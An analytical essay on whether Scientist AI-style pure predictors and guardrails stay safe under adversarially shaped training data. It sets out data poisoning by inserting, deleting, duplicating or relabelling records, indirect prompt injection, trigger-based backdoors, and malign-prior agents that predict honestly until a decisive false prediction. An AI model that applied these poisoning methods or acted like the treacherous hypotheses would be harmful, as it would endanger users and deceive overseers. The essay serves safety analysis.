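# Can a pure predictor stay safe when its training data has been adversarially shaped?

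## Pure predictors and the ways training data can be shaped

A pure predictor is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that outputs probabilities or forecasts and has not been trained to bring about any outcome. For example, a weather model may put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, but it is not built to favour rain over sun. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, would like very capable future systems to be pure predictors rather than agents, which pursue goals and may pursue the wrong ones. A prominent current design is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the organisation LawZero. The argument for such designs is roughly that a system without goals has no motive to deceive, so it will report what its data support. The reassurance this offers depends on the data and on who influenced them.

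Suppose a company sells a chatbot for health questions. Before each reply goes out, a predictor estimates the probability that it will harm the user, and the software withholds the reply if the estimate is above 5%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using predictors this way and calls such a predictor a guardrail. The company's guardrail learned from incident reports, each of which pairs a past reply with a note on whether the user came to harm. Support staff write the reports from the complaints that reach them, and the company loses business every time the guardrail withholds a reply. The company therefore benefits from low estimates and partly controls the data used to train the guardrail.

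### Predicting an agent and being one

Bengio and colleagues argue that a machine could predict what an agent will do without sharing the agent's goals, as a detective can predict a burglar's actions without wanting to steal. They break agency into three properties, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. Intelligence doesn't require affordances, since someone with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it values winning over losing. A classifier trained only to put high probability on the right answer is not, but on this account it would have a preference if its designers gave one class double weight in training. A company that wants a cautious guardrail would therefore do better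 to lower the 5% threshold than to weight the training. Bengio and colleagues argue that the dangers they fear require all three properties, so removing goal-directedness would deal with most ways of losing control of an AI.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent more sharply, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. In the paper's example of an agent, a mouse on ice steps left or right and ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and the cheese lies to the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right then gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If someone moves the cheese so that it lies to the right with probability 0.1, and the mouse finds out, the mouse will step left. A predictor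 watching the mouse will also switch its forecast from right to left, but only because the mouse switched. If the predictor's maker instead started to earn money from every forecast of "left", a pure predictor's forecast would not change.

The test gives a less comfortable answer when it includes the process that created a system. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves the same way, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. By the same reasoning, a pure predictor together with a person who picks its training records to get a particular result is an agent, and the predictor's estimates serve that person's goal even though the predictor has none. If the support staff learned that high harm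 estimates now brought in customers, they would file different reports.

Some evidence also suggests that predicting and acting are different skills. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that language models tuned with human feedback to interact with people get worse at predicting the next word of arbitrary documents. They suggest that tuned models concentrate probability on stretches of text that recur across their answers to the same prompt. This would help keep a long answer coherent, but leave less probability for documents that lack those stretches. The finding is more relevant to how accurately a model predicts than to how dangerous it is.

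### What a predictor computes

In the idealised designs, the predictor has no goal, and Bayes' rule determines its output. It starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any data, and updates the prior on a dataset to get a posterior. Suppose a chatbot's replies about sleeping pills are either risky, harming one user in ten, or mild, harming one in a hundred, and the prior gives each possibility 50%. If 20 incident reports arrive and 2 of them record harm, that result is about 18 times as probable if the replies are risky as if they are mild, so the posterior probability of "risky" is about 95%. The predictor then averages over both hypotheses (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 1%) to forecast a harm probability of about 9.5% for the next such reply, and the guardrail withholds it.

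Real proposals have far more hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues want a prior over theories of the world in which a theory's weight falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. Averaging over that many theories exactly is infeasible, so they would train a neural network to approximate it.

Training of this sort needs a way to score forecasts. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster does best by reporting its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) writes S(p, q) for the expected score of reporting p when outcomes follow q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the maximum. One strictly proper rule sets the penalty equal to the squared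 gap between forecast and outcome, with harm as 1 and no harm as 0. A forecaster who believes the chance of harm is 10% expects a penalty of 0.090 for reporting 10% and 0.096 for reporting 2%. Another strictly proper rule uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and the standard loss for training language models is the negative of that score.

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies of what it predicts. Of 200 replies that a calibrated guardrail rates at 10%, about 20 should turn out harmful. This is a weak requirement, because if 3% of all replies cause harm, a guardrail that rates every reply at 3% is calibrated and never blocks anything. Calibration also depends on the records used to check it. If staff record only half of the injuries, a predictor can match their records perfectly while predicting half the true injury rate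 for users, and testing it on further reports from the same records will not reveal the error. A proper scoring rule has the same limitation, because someone has to supply the outcomes it scores against.

### Oracles

The older form of the proposal is an Oracle AI, which does not act in the world except by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this idea in *Thinking inside the box*. They reasoned that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to its goals, that those goals might be flawed, and that solving this problem in general had proved harder than expected. Confining the system to answering questions limits the actions it can take. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), another advantage is that designers can build a question-answering system without long-term goals. Armstrong,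 Sandberg and Bostrom still thought this narrow approach raised considerable difficulties.

A predictor's answers can change what happens. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle maximises reward, containment is perfect, and at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release the oracle, giving it the greatest possible reward. Such an oracle gives that answer. The paper proposes two safer designs. A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its operators have good reason to think harmless, in the extreme case "yes" and "no". A counterfactual oracle can give a wider range of answers, but it earns reward only when nobody reads them. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs, in which the answer stays hidden and an automated system later scores it against the real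 outcome using a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with zero reward and then read the answer. The oracle therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers, and its best policy is to report the expected outcome in a world where nobody sees the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network's error went to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

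The counterfactual design removes the motive to manipulate readers only if nobody can manipulate the automated scoring, a condition Armstrong and O'Rourke mention in passing. Meeting this condition is the chatbot company's main problem. It could hide the harm estimate, send the reply anyway and wait for the outcome, but the outcome would be recorded in an incident report written by support staff. The oracle would therefore learn to forecast what the staff will file, even though it has no motive to mislead anyone.

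Much of this work assumed a finished, goal-seeking intelligence in a box. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes training a system so that it is very unlikely to form any preferences. That would make the box less important, but it would not address the reports.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Someone who calls a predictor safe may mean that its answers are accurate, that it has no hidden aims, or that using its answers does not cause harm. A predictor can easily have one of these properties without the others. An accurate answer about how to build a weapon can help someone cause harm. A guardrail that rates every reply at 40% is very inaccurate, but its main effect is to make the chatbot useless. A predictor can also be accurate and have hidden aims. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, depositors react to a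 published forecast of a bank run so that either 10% or 90% would prove correct, and a hidden preference could determine which one the predictor gives.

Now suppose the support staff quietly delete the 2 harmful reports about sleeping pills and leave the 18 harmless ones. The probability of the "risky" hypothesis drops to about 15%, the estimated harm falls from 9.5% to 2.4%, and the guardrail lets the reply through. If the true rate is one in ten, the estimate is too low by a factor of four and people will get hurt. Yet the predictor's prior and update rule haven't changed, and it has no more stake in the result than before. It is still honest as Bengio and colleagues use the word in their 2026 paper. They call a predictor honest if its outputs depend on the prior, the model class and the data, and never on the consequences of its answers, and they state that an honest predictor can be mistaken.

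Training data might be able to plant aims in a predictor. A language model trained to continue human text imitates people, who have goals, and Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that certain contexts can elicit a persona that deceives to protect itself. Whoever chooses the training text has some influence over these personas. The distinction between corrupted answers and corrupted aims is clearest for an ideal Bayesian predictor, and how well it holds for a neural network trained on human writing is an empirical question.

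### Five ways to shape the data

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training records. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as inserting or modifying training samples. Deleting and duplicating records should also count, since they affect a learner in the same way. The problem predates language models. The earliest attacks NIST describes were in 2006, on software that generated signatures of computer worms, and in 2008, on spam filters.

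In the sleeping-pill file, the method has little effect on the result. The figures below assume a predictor that treats the file's contents as a fair sample.

| What the staff do | Harmful reports | Harmless reports | Estimated harm | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 18 | 9.5% | withholds reply |
| Invent 36 harmless reports | 2 | 54 | 4.3% | releases reply |
| Delete the harmful reports | 0 | 18 | 2.4% | releases reply |
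| Add two copies of each harmless report | 2 | 54 | 4.3% | releases reply |
| Relabel the harmful reports as harmless | 0 | 20 | 2.2% | releases reply |

Adding false records is the crudest approach, and it can make a guardrail too strict or too lax. A competitor might invent injuries until the guardrail withheld everything, which is an example of what NIST calls availability breakdown. False records also appear in training data without an attacker. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a sentence such as "AI will never surpass humans" in the training text proves only that someone wrote it. One defence is contextualization, which means rewriting the text to distinguish "source S said X" from "X is true".

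Deleting or duplicating true records adds no false entries, so contextualization has nothing to flag. Software can search for exact copies, but a deleted report leaves nothing to inspect, and probably only an independent source, such as hospital admissions, would reveal that it is missing.

An attacker can also leave the reports unchanged and corrupt how they are processed. For example, a clerk could code two hospital visits as "user dissatisfied, no harm", or an import script could drop every report longer than a page when the long reports are the serious ones. NIST distinguishes control over training data from control over labels, model parameters and the source code of the learning algorithm, including third-party libraries. Guarding the labels is not enough, because NIST also lists "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker does not control how the poisoned samples are labelled.

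People's reactions to earlier predictions can distort training data without anyone intending it. A deployed guardrail withholds replies with high estimates, so those replies never produce incident reports, and the next version of the predictor learns only from replies that the previous version let through. Publishing a forecast can also change the event it predicts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* gives the example of traders who read a prediction of next week's share price and trade on it. This is called performative prediction. Bengio and colleagues keep such effects out of the training run in progress but allow observed consequences of deployment into later datasets as ordinary records.

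Many AI systems look up documents before they answer a question, so an attacker can bypass training by planting hostile text in those documents. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and lists it among the attacks on generative AI. Suppose the guardrail consults the manufacturer's leaflet before it rates a reply about sleeping pills, and the manufacturer has added a paragraph saying that a clinical panel found the chatbot's advice harmless. A Bayesian predictor would treat this paragraph as evidence, just as it would an incident report. The paragraph would distort only the answers for which the predictor reads it, and an audit of the training set would not find it.

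A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when a particular trigger is present. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. In the chatbot's case, the trigger could be a phrase that lowers the harm estimate for any reply containing it. Ordinary testing would miss the backdoor unless a tester happened to use the phrase.

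## The Scientist AI safety argument and what it assumes about data

The safety argument for Scientist AI is mainly about hidden aims. A team led by Bengio published a formal version in June 2026 and revised it in July, in the same paper that defines honesty for predictors. Its central result, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is that training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under stated conditions. The proof takes a few lines and is sound, but the team measures danger using the posterior, so the measurement becomes unreliable if someone corrupts the data.

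### From raw text to a guarded answer

The pipeline starts with contextualization, which labels every training record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the place and time. Records count as communication acts unless they clearly qualify as factual. The statement that the Earth orbits the Sun can enter as a fact, while the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s² enters as something the Flat Earth Society wrote in its FAQ. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it becomes a true record when written as "Yoshua said 'Hello!'".

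Factual statements and communication acts have different syntax, so a user can later enter a statement in the factual form and get the probability that it is true, rather than the probability that someone would write it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. Almost everything in the chatbot company's incident file would be a communication act. A laboratory's reading of the drug level in a chatbot user's blood could count as factual, but "the user came to no harm" would be recorded as something a support worker wrote.

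The team then defines the predictor, Q, as a neural network that takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability of y given x. It keeps no memory of earlier queries. Its theories are causal models, which are programs that compute whether each statement is true from the statement's direct causes and some random noise. The prior, P₀, gives every causal model some probability, and updating it on Dₙ, a dataset of n records, produces the posterior, Pₙ. Training minimises a loss, J, which is zero if Q matches Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise, so the target is whatever posterior the prior and the dataset produce.

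For many important questions, such as what people want, the data contain only communication acts. The team therefore requires training to consider "x is true" as a possible explanation whenever a record reports that someone claimed x. Whether x is true is a latent variable, meaning that it never appears directly in the data. A second network, the Explainer, generates these variables along with other explanations, such as the writer's motives. Q assigns each explanation a probability, and the system can average its answer over several sets of explanations. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio compared this to a psychologist who wants to know why a person said something and doesn't simply believe it.

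Suppose, hypothetically, that a reply harms one user in ten, and support staff write "no harm" for every unharmed user and half of the harmed ones. A predictor that treats such a note as fact puts the probability of harm at zero. A predictor that treats it as a communication act puts the probability at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or 5.3%. This is much better, but it depends on how often staff write "no harm" for harmed users, which the predictor also has to learn from data.

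Ordinary software around the predictor, called the scaffold, controls which answers are released. The designers choose a harmful event, H. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold gets two estimates from the predictor: the probability of H if it releases the answer, and the probability of H if it releases nothing. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold, α. If the probability of harm is 10% with the sleeping-pill reply and 2% without it, the log-odds rise from −3.9 to −2.2, an increase of 1.7. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

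Under this rule, withholding a reply counts as safe. But a user who asks whether they have taken an overdose could be harmed if the guardrail withholds the reply. The team leaves such cases to a separate analysis.

### How the proposal changed

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues described two learned components, without equations. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would answer questions by averaging over those theories. They planned to train the inference machine largely on synthetic examples from the world model, using generative flow networks, which learn to sample explanations in proportion to their probability. Since more computing power can produce more synthetic examples, they expected accuracy to depend on computing power rather than on the supply of real data. Synthetic examples would not help against poisoning, because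 a world model with corrupted theories would produce corrupted examples.

The 2025 proposal already distinguished "someone wrote X" from "X is true". Later that year, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) called the step that separates the two a "truthification pipeline". (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned rather than what a person would say.) *The Scientist AI*, a March 2026 white paper (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divided the system into an estimator, which has to be neutral, and a generator, which may produce misleading or self-serving arguments because the estimator will judge them. The formal paper similarly separates the predictor from the Explainer, and adds exact definitions and a bound that applies at every step of training. The 2025 argument relied instead on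 what happens as computing power grows without limit.

The short-term plan in 2025 was to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing language model. The 2026 guarantees require a predictor trained only on contextualized data, so the team does not start from a pretrained language model, although they suggest trying that as an experiment. The theorem would therefore not apply to a guardrail that a company built from an off-the-shelf model.

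The programme's aims have widened to include an agent, which the published theorem does not cover. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this agent is the step after guardrails, and that it would be built on the same principles and choose actions by using the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

### Consequence-invariance

LawZero illustrates the worry about hidden aims with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast the World Cup. The player could ensure a correct forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then deliberately playing badly. A predictor might learn to do something similar if training favoured forecasts that made themselves come true.

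Consequence-invariance is meant to prevent this. In its practical form, it forbids the loss, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network from favouring a predictor because of what its deployed answers would cause, whether those effects are observed, predicted or desired. For example, the chatbot company could not choose between two versions of its guardrail by checking which earned more, or even which made smaller errors, after launch. The predictor may still answer questions about the effects of its own answers, and a separate rule in the scaffold handles answers that change what they predict.

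Formally, consequence invariance is a symmetry condition. It uses relabellings σ of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve all prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that has not been tossed. The predictor σQ answers each query as Q would answer the relabelled query. The loss J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ, and the training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to step from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′. A loss that gave a bonus for causing heads would not be consequence-invariant.

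The posterior itself is invariant under the relabelling σ. The relabelling leaves Dₙ unchanged, because the records lie in the past, and it preserves P₀ by definition, so Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy | σx, Dₙ) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x).

To show what the condition rules out, the team describes a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor outputs a probability of moving right. If that probability is between 25% and 75%, the number moves right with exactly that probability, so the predictions can steer the number. Invariance under swapping left and right requires any push at position z to have an equal and opposite push at −z. This rules out steering towards +5, which involves pushing right at both 3 and −3, but permits steering towards 0, which involves pushing left at 3 and right at −3. The protection only works against goals that break some symmetry, and the team calls this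 a critical caveat that they have not analysed. They also leave open exactly how the practical rule relates to the formal one.

Poisoning exposes a different gap, because the proof that the posterior is invariant holds for any fixed dataset, including one that a saboteur chose. If the support staff delete the harmful reports so that the guardrail will release more replies, they are selecting data for its consequences, but the resulting posterior also passes the test. The practical rule doesn't prevent this either, since it restricts the loss, the updates and the choice of version, none of which the staff changed. The team therefore lists a neutral dataset as a separate ingredient of the safety case.

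### The bound on dangerous predictors

In the theorem, a predictor Q is dangerous if its excess risk, a_H(Q), is above A_safe, a limit that the designers choose. Excess risk is the log-odds of the harmful event H when Q answers queries behind its own guardrail throughout a deployment, minus the log-odds of H if the scaffold always withheld Q's answers. Both probabilities come from the posterior, Pₙ. A_safe applies to the deployment as a whole, unlike α, which applies to single answers.

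The other symbols describe training:

- ν₀ is the probability distribution over predictors at random initialisation, and νₜ is the distribution after t training steps.
- A loss band is the set of predictors whose loss J falls within a given narrow interval.
- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band at initialisation.
- C_bad is a finite number such that, at every step and in every band, the dangerous fraction is at most C_bad times what it was at initialisation.

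Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step t,

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof groups the predictors that training might produce at step t by loss band. The probability of a dangerous predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the probability of landing in the band times the dangerous fraction inside it. That fraction is at most C_bad times its initial value, and the initial value is at most R_shell. Since the band probabilities add up to 1, the sum is at most C_bad × R_shell. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

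As the team says, this is just algebra once C_bad exists. The safety case depends on the two numbers being small, and nobody can compute either directly.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. The team gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge about 100 safety-critical turns for each of 100 users to cause harm on that scale. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio had used a smaller example in his 2025 talk. If only one move in a hundred is good in the board game Go, a player who makes 100 random moves has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of playing a winning game.

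The team states that the theorem does not assume independence and that the 1% is invented. Independence accounts for nearly all of the effect, though. If a network had a 1% chance of interpreting "harm" as only physical injury, all 10,000 errors could occur together with 1% probability. The team discusses similar shifts in meaning and expects them to be rare, because a network that misinterprets a term should contradict paraphrases and logical consequences elsewhere in the data, which would raise its loss.

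Appendix B of the paper uses a geometric argument instead of the product. It treats a predictor's errors on d queries as a vector in d dimensions and supposes that a harmful plan depends on m of those dimensions. If the vector points in a random direction, those m dimensions contain m/d of its squared length on average, and large departures from the average are exponentially rare. For example, if 10,000 of a million queries are relevant to the plan, they would be expected to contain 1% of the squared length. If the plan needs them to contain 10%, the paper's formula gives a probability below 10 to the power of minus 31,000 that they do. The errors of real networks don't point in random directions, and the team warns that the estimate could fail badly if networks can vary in the harmful directions with little increase in loss.

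The team argues that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training could still concentrate on them by accident if dangerousness correlated with something the optimiser responds to, such as gradient size. The team proposes checking for such correlations among predictors with similar losses, and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it.

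### The fallback result

Appendix A offers a simpler result for readers who doubt the claim about C_bad. As computing power grows, the trained predictor Qₜ approaches the posterior Pₙ on the queries of interest, so the guarded system comes to behave like Pₙ with its own guardrail. If that ideal system is safe, meaning that a_H(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe, then the excess risk of the trained system also ends up no higher than A_safe. This result does not cover a network deployed before training has converged, so the main theorem is needed for that case.

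The rule for single answers does not guarantee guardrail adequacy, the condition that a_H(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe. Suppose α is 0.1 and the chatbot gives 100 replies, each raising the log-odds of harm by 0.09. Every reply passes, but if the increases add up, they total 9, which would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 89%. The team therefore says that someone must check or assume adequacy for each harmful event and each deployment, and suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases.

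The main theorem also depends on adequacy, though less obviously. If the posterior were dangerous, predictors very close to it would generally be dangerous too. The lowest loss bands would then contain almost only dangerous predictors, so R_shell would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless.

### What the data have to be like

The assumptions about data are spread through the paper. The table below lists them, with an example of how the chatbot company's file could violate each one.

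| Assumption | What it requires | A way to break it |
|---|---|---|
| True observations | Every event that the dataset records as observed really happened | Someone forges a blood test, and it enters as a measurement |
| Informative data | As the dataset grows, it reveals as much about the world's causal structure as the observable variables can | Staff keep resubmitting the same 20 reports |
| Realizable model class | At least one theory under the prior is correct | The designers leave out every theory in which advice can injure people |
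| Neutral prior | The prior does not favour a theory because of what would happen if the predictor relied on it | The company supplies a prior that gives 99.9% to "our replies are harmless" |
| Neutral data collection | Nobody built the dataset so that the deployed posterior would have a particular effect | Staff delete harmful reports so that the guardrail releases more replies |

Requiring the data to be informative does not rule out missing records. Formally, the dataset's mutual information with the causal models (how much one reveals about the other) must approach that of all observable variables. The team counts a variable as directly observable only if the collection process has some chance of recording it. On a strict reading, if staff never record a certain kind of injury, that injury need not count as observable, and the dataset can be fully informative without it.

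The way the team models data collection helps somewhat. The posterior takes into account which statement was recorded each time, as well as that the statement was true. So in principle its theories can include "staff delete harmful reports", and a file with suspiciously few such reports can count as evidence for that theory. How much this helps depends on the prior and on whether anything else in the data points to deletion.

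The team explicitly excludes data-selection attacks from its analysis. They think selecting data to produce a chosen effect would be difficult, particularly after contextualization, and very unlikely to happen by accident. This is plausible for an elaborate plot, in which the posterior has to guide people through many steps. It is much less plausible for the chatbot company, where a lower estimate of harm is enough. Ordinary under-reporting lowers that estimate, even if nobody thinks of it as an attack.

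The team nevertheless expects partial robustness, mainly because of contextualization. If a document contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the dataset records that someone wrote them, and the predictor isn't trained to follow instructions. Likewise, a poisoned record is evidence that some source made a claim, and the predictor weighs the possibility that the claim is true against other explanations of why the source made it. The two exceptions the team names are attacks that systematically affect the training distribution and attacks on the contextualizer, the software that sorts and labels the records.

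In the white paper, Fornasiere and colleagues were more confident. They imagined an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. They argued that a model trained on the raw text would come to repeat the claim, whereas a contextualized dataset "has no such issue", because each repetition only teaches the model more about the people who make it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that false beliefs within a group explain the flat-Earth claims better than a flat Earth does, given everything else we know about the planet. The example favours the argument because satellites and centuries of measurements support that judgement. For a new chatbot's advice on sleeping pills, the staff's reports may be nearly all the evidence there is, so there would be little else to counter a flood of false ones.

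After Bengio's 2025 talk, an audience member asked him about the contextualizer exception, saying that an adversary who knew about the pipeline could target it with poisoning or backdoors. He replied that the designers would reserve the factual syntax for data they know to be true and label everything else with its source. This policy would keep a falsehood from counting as fact just because a poisoner posted it. It also makes the factual category more valuable to attack, since a forged measurement accepted as fact would not be discounted for the possibility that its source was lying. The team's precautions are to check the quality of suspicious observations and to be more cautious where labels may be wrong. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network uses source labels well.

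In its public summary, LawZero describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case addresses only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. It does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that use the predictor. The exclusion of one-off mistakes matters for the sleeping-pill guardrail because a single bad reply could kill someone, even if the predictor's errors are not coordinated. The paper also excludes manipulated data, which the summary does not list as an exclusion, as well as adversarial queries, interactions between several predictors, and corrections for finite data and computing power.

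### Analysis: when the posterior itself is wrong

Bengio's team acknowledges that someone might engineer the data so that the posterior steers a deployment towards harm. They do not work out how this would affect the theorem, but one can do so from their definitions.

Suppose that poisoned reports lead the posterior to put the probability of harm at 0.1% whether or not the scaffold releases the chatbot's replies, when the true probability is 0.1% without release and 20% with it. The posterior log-odds are equal in the two cases, so the measured excess risk is zero, and a predictor that matches the posterior exactly counts as safe for any A_safe above zero. The excess under the true probabilities is about 5.5. The guardrail relies on the same estimates, so it withholds nothing.

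A defender of the design could object that a good Bayesian would never be so sure. If the posterior kept a 5% probability on the theory that someone had tampered with the reports and that the true risk was 20%, the estimate of harm after release would be about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. The log-odds would rise by 2.4, and a cautious guardrail would withhold the replies. This is an advantage of averaging over theories rather than picking the best one, because an attacker has to make tampering look unlikely as well as make the replies look harmless. The theorem doesn't show how hard that is, because it takes the posterior as given.

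The same problem affects the argument from rarity. Suppose someone has planted the false belief that a certain style of conversation never makes users of the mental-health chatbot worse. If the chatbot uses that style throughout, the posterior underestimates the danger on all 10,000 turns. These estimates are wrong about the world but match Pₙ, so a predictor that reproduces them all can have a loss of exactly zero. The figure of 10 to the power of minus 20,000 is the chance that 10,000 separate deviations from the posterior align by chance. An attacker can cause all 10,000 underestimates with one false belief, and none of them is an error in the sense the rarity argument uses.

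Parts of the design that improve accuracy when data is limited would also help the false belief spread. The team requires predictions about the future to reuse causal mechanisms that past data already constrain, and they expect a single underlying fact to explain many different records. If that explanation is false, the predictor will apply it consistently to every related query, so tests for contradictions between answers will find none.

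Measuring danger with the true probabilities instead of the posterior would make the dependence on good data visible but would not remove it. The proof would still work, because it does not depend on how "dangerous" is defined. In the poisoned example, however, the posterior itself would then be dangerous, along with every predictor close enough to give similar estimates on the relevant queries. The lowest loss bands would be full of dangerous predictors, so R_shell would be close to 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

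The fallback result has the same weakness. The guardrail is adequate when measured by the poisoned posterior, so the condition in Appendix A holds. The trained system then converges on an excess risk of zero while the true risk stays at 20%. More computing power makes this worse, if anything, because a less accurate predictor might have blocked some of the replies by mistake. Accuracy and safety reinforce each other, as LawZero says they do, only if a predictor that is closer to the posterior is also closer to the truth about harm.

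All of this can happen even if the predictor hides nothing. If an auditor asked the Explainer why the harm estimates were so low, the answer might well state the planted belief openly, with a high probability attached. But the auditor would again need an independent source to recognise that the belief is false.

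## Hostile agents among the predictor's hypotheses

The prior can make the posterior dangerous even if every record is true. A very broad prior gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and some of those programs contain agents with goals. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that such agents might predict accurately until a false prediction served their goals, and that an honest predictor would then report that false prediction. People call a prior with this weakness "malign".

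### How a simple prior could favour them

The argument usually concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealised prior over sequences of data. Every program that prints a sequence adds to its probability, and a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length. The description-length prior suggested for Scientist AI is closely related. The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so a program that simulates a universe for trillions of years counts as simple if the universe's laws are short.

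Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), the standard exposition, considers a predictor of what someone will type next. A program could simulate the person, the Earth or the whole universe and read off the keystrokes. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and this program could be shorter if the other universe has simpler laws. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a procedure for reading out data would together take about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The data behind an important decision would be at least a million bytes long.

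The inhabitants of such a universe might discover that their physics is simple and infer that anyone who uses a Solomonoff prior gives their universe some weight. They could then control a short program's predictions by controlling the region of their universe that it reads. They would match our data long enough to keep their weight, then send one false prediction at a moment that mattered, perhaps when people here were deciding which program to write and run next. Xu answers the objection that a program that turns treacherous must be longer than one that doesn't by arguing that nobody has to write the betrayal into the program, because the inhabitants think of it themselves.

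The inhabitants can also concentrate their efforts on important decisions in universes that use a version of the prior that suits them. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to one in a billion uses such a version, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the rest, the inhabitants gain the equivalent of 30 to 40 bits of program length.

### What the data can remove

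Suppose the sleeping-pill guardrail has two hypotheses. The honest one puts the chance of harm from the next reply at 10%. The hostile one gave the same probabilities as the honest one for every past record, but puts the chance of harm from this reply at zero. If the hostile hypothesis is 20 bits longer, it starts about a million (2²⁰) times less likely. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the latest record. As long as those probabilities are equal, the ratio of the weights stays at about a million to one, however many records are added.

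If the odds against the hostile hypothesis are a million to one, it barely affects the estimate. The outcome depends on whether it really is the longer of the two hypotheses.

| Length of the hostile hypothesis | Its share of the posterior | Estimated harm | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits longer | 0.0001% | 10.0% | withholds reply |
| 3 bits longer | 11% | 8.9% | withholds reply |
| Equal | 50% | 5.0% | releases reply |
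| 3 bits shorter | 89% | 1.1% | releases reply |
| 20 bits shorter | 99.9999% | 0.00001% | releases reply |

The number of hostile hypotheses matters as well as their length. About a million different hostile hypotheses, each 20 bits longer than the honest one, would together have as much prior weight as a single hostile hypothesis the same length as the honest one.

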